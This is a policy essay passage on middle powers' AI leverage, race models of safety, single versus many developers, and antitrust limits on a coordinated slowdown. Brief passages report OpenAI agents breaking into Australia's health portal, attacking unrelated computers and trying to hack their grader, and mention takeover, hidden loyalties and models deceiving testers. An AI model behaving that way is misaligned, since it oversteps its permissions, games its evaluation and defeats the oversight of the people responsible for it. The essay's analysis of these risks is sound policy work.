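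Other writers think these countries should put their effort into using AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Doing so would make a country richer, but it would also make switching providers more expensive and losing access more damaging. Ball now works for OpenAI, which would gain from this advice.

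### Hosting data centers in return for access

A country with cheap power and land can offer to host the leading companies' data centers. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington on a campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice what all of OpenAI's data centers drew at the end of that year. OpenAI is to be one of the campus's main users. The Emirati company G42 later got permission to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for itself, about a third as many as one of the planned European sites would have.

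A host country can tax a data center, regulate it or cut off its power. But it can't run the company's models without the company, and Washington can stop the supply of new chips. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 illustrates the difference between hosting and owning. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. The US government says it is concerned that chips could end up in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule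 also tightens scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers.

The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that Europe would be foolish to make this bargain, because it would hand American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and end up more dependent on them. She is right if Europe gets only a promise of access in return. A host country would do better to insist on owning some of the chips.

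### Running open-weight models

A country can protect itself against cut-offs by running open-weight models on its own chips. According to Goujon and colleagues, some businesses already use frontier models for complex work and cheap open-weight ones for routine tasks. A government could do the same and keep an open model ready for essential services. In the example above, if the alternative were already running, there would be no $3 billion switching cost, so the most the supplier could charge would fall from $9 billion to $6 billion.

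The country would still depend mostly on China for new models, and the Chinese government could stop their release. If a model repeats the Communist Party's views, users can retrain it, but a hidden loyalty would be much harder to find.

### Pooling resources

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they could keep some real choice. Leicht, who urged them to compete on adoption, has also argued that a group of allied democracies should build frontier models. Reed reports that Leicht puts the cost at around $500 billion over four years.

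That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States, and about three times the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach $125 billion a year in about ten months, and the governments would probably still be negotiating where to put the data centers. Pooled projects can succeed, but they can take decades. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, began in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

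Countries without a leading AI company could pool the leverage some of them have over the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment consider such chokepoints valuable in almost every technological future (*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Most countries don't have one. IPPR's *Locked in* says even Britain is unlikely to control one alone and recommends that it work with other middle powers.

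These threats also take time to work. Anthropic's models became unavailable within hours of the order, but if ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories would keep making chips and existing data centers would keep running. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, since every new AI chip needs it. A country that did either would also lose some of its most valuable exports.

### Regulating foreign companies

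A large market can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a model developer's worldwide revenue, which would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic at its July revenue rate. Such rules could address problems like the one Australia had this year. Görgen reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the public health system's portal in June, and that OpenAI learned of it in August but told the government only on September 10, through a public mailbox.

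Companies can respond to a country's rules by withholding their products. Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content. The US government may also take the company's side. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks. European rules also cannot make an American company provide a model that the US government has ordered it to withhold.

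### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei calls on democracies to stop treating AI as an ordinary export. He proposes a coalition whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and help spread its economic benefits. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, but would otherwise keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, persuaded by the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out.

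He argues that advanced AI will be the main source of military and economic power. A country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If autocracies developed it first, they might also be able to repress their people permanently. The supply chain is the obvious place to act because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of it, and each country's export controls work poorly if the others keep selling.

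Goujon and colleagues also favor a coalition, but for reasons of industrial scale. China has a huge protected home market and enormous production capacity, and they think the United States can match it only by pooling demand and production with its allies. But they criticize policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology.

The main objection to Amodei's coalition is that it would turn a loose division into two formal blocs. A country that didn't meet its standards, or didn't want to choose a side, would have good reason to buy from China. Beijing could retaliate by withholding the critical minerals, magnets and batteries that much of the coalition's industry needs.

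The coalition would also leave most members dependent on the same few American companies. Amodei's list covers chips, equipment, intelligence and economic benefits, but it doesn't guarantee members access to the best models or a copy of the weights. Yet the Netherlands and South Korea would give up their strongest leverage if they agreed to share equipment and memory freely. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as copies of the models that run in data centers in their own countries and that Washington could not turn off. American companies and officials would resist, because each extra copy would make the weights easier to steal.

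Amodei's company would gain from the plan, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and open allied markets to its products. His argument about autocracies could still be right, but member countries would depend on American goodwill, and the June order made no exception for allies.

### If the gap grew quickly

In what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call "Chokepoint World", AI progresses quickly and followers can't copy the best systems. The US government would then have more reason to restrict access. Suppose the American model in the earlier example improves until its work is worth $60 billion a year, while the best alternative stays at $15 billion. The supplier could charge up to $49 billion. At that price, the country would be left with $11 billion, the same as if it had switched at the start, and the supplier would get all of the gain from the improvement.

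A new domestic developer would be little help in that world, and one shared by several countries would help only if it already had its data centers. Segal thinks middle powers might never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself. Open-weight models would still keep hospitals and tax offices running if the supplier cut off access, which is a good reason to install them now. But having one ready would lower the most the supplier could charge only from $49 billion to $46 billion. A country would also lose much of the leverage it gets from controlling access to its market, because turning away the leading product would hurt it badly, and it could not regulate a model that the developer used only in-house.

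Supply-chain chokepoints would be the most lasting source of leverage, as long as the leader still needed new chips and memory. They would work better as part of an agreement signed in advance than as a threat made during a crisis, when waiting a few months for a cutoff to take effect might be too long. A country hosting a data center could cut its power immediately, but a company that foresaw this would keep its most important research in its home country.

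Most countries have no large data centers and no essential part of the AI supply chain to bargain with. Their best leverage is that American and Chinese companies both want their business. They would lose some of that leverage if they joined a coalition that required them to give up Chinese suppliers.

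## Is the world safer with one leading developer, three or many?

A country that buys AI from abroad is better off with several suppliers, and so is a government whose contractor refuses its terms. But each additional developer is another company that could lose control of its AI, and it gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A lone developer would not be in a race, but there would be nobody to stop it if it made a bad mistake or abused its position.

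### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

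A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

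*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*.

Safety falls as *n* rises because a team that seldom wins loses little by making its wins riskier.

The result changes if teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to keep up, while strong ones don't need to. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. The table applies the formulas for the three cases with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

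| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams nearly always mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

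Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their 2013 model is safest when teams don't know about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and a disaster ends the profits of both. If each can see what the other is doing, a company that speeds up soon loses its advantage because its rival does the same. If capabilities stay hidden until release, it can build a large lead before the rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't react to one another. AI developers watch one another and change their plans constantly, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

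The 2013 result depends on several other assumptions, which together favor monopoly. The first team to build the AI takes the whole prize, so second place is worth nothing. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so careless teams that lose add no danger of their own. Precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution and never fail. A real monopolist might be careless, or might not know how to make its AI safe.

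Enmity between teams can affect the risk more than the number of teams does. When three teams know everything about one another, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 53 percent to 32 percent, while removing one team cuts it only to 42 percent.

### How much does each extra company add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a developer must gain from another month's delay before it will accept the delay. The threshold for *N* competing developers is

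*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the market, and π is the value of winning it relative to everything the companies stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

| Developers | Threshold (percent of hazard per month) | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
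|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under one common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Merging three companies into two would lower the risk by 22 percentage points, while putting all three under a common rule would lower it by 69, if they accepted the rule. A lone developer would have the same threshold as companies under that rule, so most of the extra risk comes from adding the second company.

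The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to give that figure for three companies. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that share a fixed pool of resources. They find that the more companies there are, the more of the pool goes into speed and the less into safety. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few companies, giving each one more computing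 power can make AI safer, because they then have enough for both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI less safe in a market of three companies.

These are theories with little data behind them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some laboratory support, which suggests that the company in third or fourth place should be watched most closely. The models also omit some of the reasons real companies have to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, a bank won't keep paying for a model that leaks its customers' data.

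### Adding up the chances of disaster

The 2013 model counts only the winner's mistakes, but a simpler calculation can include every developer's. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one of *n* developers causes one is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten.

But rivals may be able to contain the damage, for example by repairing software that a runaway AI is attacking. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of containing any given disaster, the damage spreads only when all *n* − 1 of them fail. The chance of at least one uncontained disaster is then

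1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5^(*n*−1))^*n*.

This assumption is probably too hopeful, because rivals with similar models would tend to fail at the same things. The last column of the table instead shows the results if any rival could contain half of all disasters and nobody could contain the other half.

| Developers | No containment | Each rival has a separate 50 percent chance | Half are containable by anyone, half by nobody |
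|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 22% |

Ten developers can be the safest arrangement or the most dangerous, depending only on what share of disasters rivals can contain. Under the assumption in the last column, that share must be about 66 percent for three developers to be as safe as one, and about 90 percent for ten.

Having several developers protects people better against abuse of power than against biological disasters. If someone releases an engineered virus, another company's AI might help design a vaccine, but people would already be dying. Rival companies could do more against a cyberattack. They would be most useful against an executive who was using AI to seize power, because he would need time and secrecy, and a company with comparable AI might discover what he was doing.

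The 5 percent risk is also unlikely to stay fixed. If competition raised it to 8 percent for each of three companies, the total risk without containment would be 22 percent. But if ten companies all used the same flawed training method, they would tend to fail together, and the total would be closer to 5 percent than to 40.

### The case for a single project

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their most advanced AI work in one project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The United States has not adopted such a program. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, to which agencies have committed over $5 billion,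 an amount Anthropic spends on compute in under seven weeks. That money is for using AI in science and covers 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

A single project would end the race among American companies. Guards and security engineers would have only one organization to protect, and the intelligence agencies would help them. An elected government, rather than a few chief executives, could decide what the most powerful systems were used for. The project would also have more computing power than any one company. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were together using about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone.

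A larger American lead over China could also make the project safer by giving it time to pause before building superintelligence. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

### The case against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain.

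A lone project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, which would make it easier to plant a secret loyalty in its AI. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would probably work very closely with the White House, which would remove much of the separation between the government and the people who build its AI. A president who controlled the only advanced AI might not let voters choose a replacement.

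Hadshar and Davidson consider designs that would limit the danger. For example, the project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. They doubt that such limits would last, because a monopoly that stopped sharing its models would have no rival to lose customers to. Only a policy would require it to share them, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore that policy.

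They also think the benefits are smaller than they look. Regulation could slow a race among companies without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or examining one another's systems. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard but would be a much more tempting target. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the weights, or even by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

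If China did merge its developers, the world would have two projects that regarded each other as enemies. The race model suggests that this could be more dangerous than having three less hostile teams. When teams know one another's capabilities, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 32 percent risk of disaster, while two with an enmity of 1 run a 42 percent risk. American companies compete hard, but each would surely rather see another American company succeed than see a disaster. Governments that fear conquest might not prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

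Hadshar and Davidson say they could be wrong for several reasons, including that only a single project might be able to keep its weights safe from China and that Congress might never pass rules that slow the companies down. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent has much more reason to accept concentrated power in return for ending the domestic race, if merging the companies would end it.

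### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project that the United States would lead and share with other governments and companies. Possible partners include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some European countries, and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, Google and OpenAI. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and get access according to what they contribute.

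The members would start by preordering the next generation of chips and training one leading model as a trial. If the trial went well, they would pay for a larger data center with each new generation of chips. The remaining private and national projects would join later. Companies could still legally train frontier models alone, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Older chips would then go to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. Members could use the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organizations to run locally.

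Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership ranks first on five qualities, but the rankings are the author's judgments, and its last place on feasibility could outweigh all the rest. Private companies rank above a national project on misuse, which fits Hadshar and Davidson's main worry.

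Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. The partnership would be more bureaucratic than a market, and the F-35 program is notorious for delays and overspending. Employing allied staff would give spies more ways in. Protecting the weights from a hostile state could require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones, which would slow research and put off recruits. Companies would have less freedom to try their own approaches. The number of leading projects would fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

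The partnership's weakest point is the allies' power within it. Voting could lead to deadlock, so Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, while allies could object or leave. The threat to leave is serious while the project needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but much less so once it has its data centers and a model that can do its own research. Partners would therefore have the same reason as members of Amodei's coalition to ask for their own copy of the weights.

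The argument about cost has also weakened since 2024. Belfield thought training could become too expensive for companies alone, but they have so far kept finding the money. The original idea was partly for governments to help companies pay, whereas governments would now have to persuade profitable rivals to merge.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and proposes an international monopoly on AGI. The monopoly would have to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship and benefit countries outside the project, so that they had less reason to steal the weights or race. Hadshar has since studied, for Forethought, an "Intelsat model" that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, much as governments shared communications satellites from 1964 on. An international monopoly would address the fear of a race between two blocs, but only if China or its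 rivals accepted second place or an equal share.

### The case for many developers

People who favor wide distribution want nobody to be able to dominate. If thousands of organizations can run and alter capable models, no executive or president can switch them all off or hide the same bias in every one.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a world might work. Some AI systems, called judges, would test thousands of specialized models for accuracy, bias and other qualities. Others, called routers, would send each question to the model best suited to it. This would spread influence among many suppliers, and Quirke and colleagues compare it to constitutional checks and balances. Several of them work for Martian, a routing company.

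They also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as independent jurors join, if each is right more often than not. If every juror is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time with three jurors and 92 percent with 11. But the theorem requires the jurors to make independent mistakes, and models that learn from the same web pages, or from one another's output, will often be wrong on the same questions. Whoever controlled the most popular router would also have great influence over what people were told.

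Open-weight models are the most direct way to spread AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have urged American developers to publish weights, according to Wheatley, while Anthropic declined in July 2026 to endorse open models. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Complete openness could end the race. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes each discovery immediately. No company can get ahead, and each company's research moves everyone toward danger equally, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who would use what they published.

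The strongest objection is the risk of misuse. A company can ban a dangerous customer or repair a faulty filter, but it can't recall published weights, and users can train the safeguards out of their own copies. The risk also grows with the number of users. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using a model to cause mass deaths, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would do so.

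Supporters of open weights can reply that far more people want to prevent such attacks than to commit them, and that open models trail the leaders by months, so defenders get better tools first. This argument is strong for computer security, where a company can find and repair a flaw before the open models catch up, but weak for an engineered virus, because making and distributing a vaccine can take longer than six months. Governments could reasonably allow open releases in general but restrict models that give real help with biological weapons.

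Wide distribution can exist alongside a small group of leaders, as it does now. Three American companies are in front, and anyone with the hardware can run an open model about half a year behind theirs. If automated research greatly increased the progress made in half a year, defenders would have a bigger advantage over criminals with open models, but open models would do much less to check the leaders.

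### What is special about three?

Three companies can watch one another fairly easily. Having every company inspect every other would be practical only for a small group, because there are three pairs among three companies but 45 among ten. If there were only two companies and they accused each other of cheating, nobody else would have the expertise to say which was right. A third company could test both claims.

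One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, which they would own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. That could work for ordinary damage, such as a broken hospital system. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the companies would still take only part of that danger into account.

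The same small number makes collusion easier. In the earlier Cournot example, three competing firms each earn 400 before fixed costs. If they secretly limited their output to what a monopoly would produce, each would earn 533. A firm that broke the deal could earn 711, a third more, until the others noticed. With ten firms, each would earn 160 by keeping the deal and 484, about three times as much, by breaking it. Three firms are therefore more likely than ten to keep a secret deal on prices or a promise to spend more on safety, but they could just as easily agree to stay quiet about one another's accidents.

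Three companies check one another only while they are about equally capable and at least one is free to object. Companies in China are unlikely to have that freedom. If one company were thirty months of progress ahead, the other two might not understand what its systems were doing.

With three companies in each bloc, the six companies would form 15 pairs, nine of them between an American company and a Chinese one. The companies in those nine pairs would be the most hostile to each other and the least able to inspect each other. Merging the three American companies would reduce the nine pairs to three, but it would also remove the only rivals that an American court could protect.

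## May rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Three rival developers could make their race less dangerous by all promising to slow down, since none would fall behind by keeping its word. American competition law may forbid that promise, because companies can use the same kind of agreement to avoid the expense of competing.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

The companies had been moving toward a joint slowdown since the summer. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). But no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs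 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

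Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

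Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly that day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

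Amodei knew that the second step was "legally challenging" and asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety without breaking the law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

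On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action in the federal court for northern California. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

The government was also unsympathetic to the companies. By early October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which seems much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The safety commitment that Trump and the companies signed on September 29 covers internal controls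 and audits but not the pace of development.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret the law to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

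The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* in 1984 that agreements to limit output usually belong to the first group. It applied the rule of reason in that case because college teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it hard to claim the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so people who think competition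 is too dangerous in their own industry have to persuade Congress rather than a court.

An AI company can therefore argue that an agreement makes its product better or helps customers compare products. It can't easily argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is a large part of Amodei's argument. Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who neither bought nor sold the AI. But a company could spend years in court before learning whether a court would do so.

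Governments have also taken action against companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, the AI companies say they would hold back dangerous technology, but *Professional Engineers* makes that difference hard to use in court.

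An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

### Did the companies agree to anything?

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that slows down on its own breaks no law, and three companies may do so at the same time if each decides separately.

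The Buist plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They call Amodei's essay the offer and Altman's reply the acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew of the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one proves intent. According to Stan, they do not claim that the safety fears are fake.

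Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would have little chance of succeeding, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together for a law, even if the law would hurt their competitors.

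It is much less clear what the four companies are supposed to have agreed to do. Altman specifically promised to match Anthropic on access for evaluators, which doesn't limit any company's output. "We need to pace the frontier" is an opinion that doesn't mention a speed, date or model. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it shows that the companies were in contact, but they could have spent those weeks on safety research without discussing a slowdown.

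The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would have been without an agreement. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the damages would be $120 million, which the law would triple to $360 million. Anthropic could pay that from a few days' revenue, so an injunction against further coordination could matter more.

### Three kinds of agreement

Sharing safety findings is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a training method teaches models to deceive their testers, and warns OpenAI and Google. All three can then fix their models sooner, and each remains free to release whatever it likes. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that a similar practice, properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks, was unlikely to break the law.

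Legal risk arises if the engineers also discuss launch dates, prices or plans for the next model. A company that learns its rival's launch is three months late can delay its own without falling behind. But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of a lawsuit may also prevent useful cooperation, including joint safety tests.

A common testing standard is riskier. If every developer used the same test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, customers and governments could compare the results. Courts usually accept such standards, but companies have sometimes rigged them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. A competitor sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the steel companies in 1988.

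AI companies could do something similar by writing a standard that only a developer with hundreds of safety staff could meet. They could also require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, which would rule out open-weight models. There may be good safety reasons for that requirement, but it would also remove the leaders' cheapest competitors. A standard would be easier to defend if small developers and outside experts helped write it, and if each company decided for itself what to do after a bad result.

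A cap on the pace of progress is the most dangerous of the three legally. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little to stop a company from carrying on.
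- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still halt another company's work, though.
- If the companies sign an agreement with one another, a court could condemn it as a limit on output without hearing their reasons.

A company will trust a pause only if its rivals have made firm commitments and somebody is checking them. Written commitments and inspection records are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists.

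The antitrust problem would mostly disappear if Congress required the pause, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves. The president may also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But an administration that regards the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

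### Exemption or guidance?

Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them, from across the political spectrum, whether the law should specially protect competitors who coordinate the release of new abilities for safety. The most common answer was that Congress should not pass an exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber does not name the experts it quotes, and it gives no counts, so the size of the majority is unknown.

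One expert wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that new technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily. The same expert thought that, under *Professional Engineers*, agencies and courts might not be able to weigh safety against competition at all. If so, guidance could help companies share findings or write standards but could do little to help them agree on a cap. At least one expert thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

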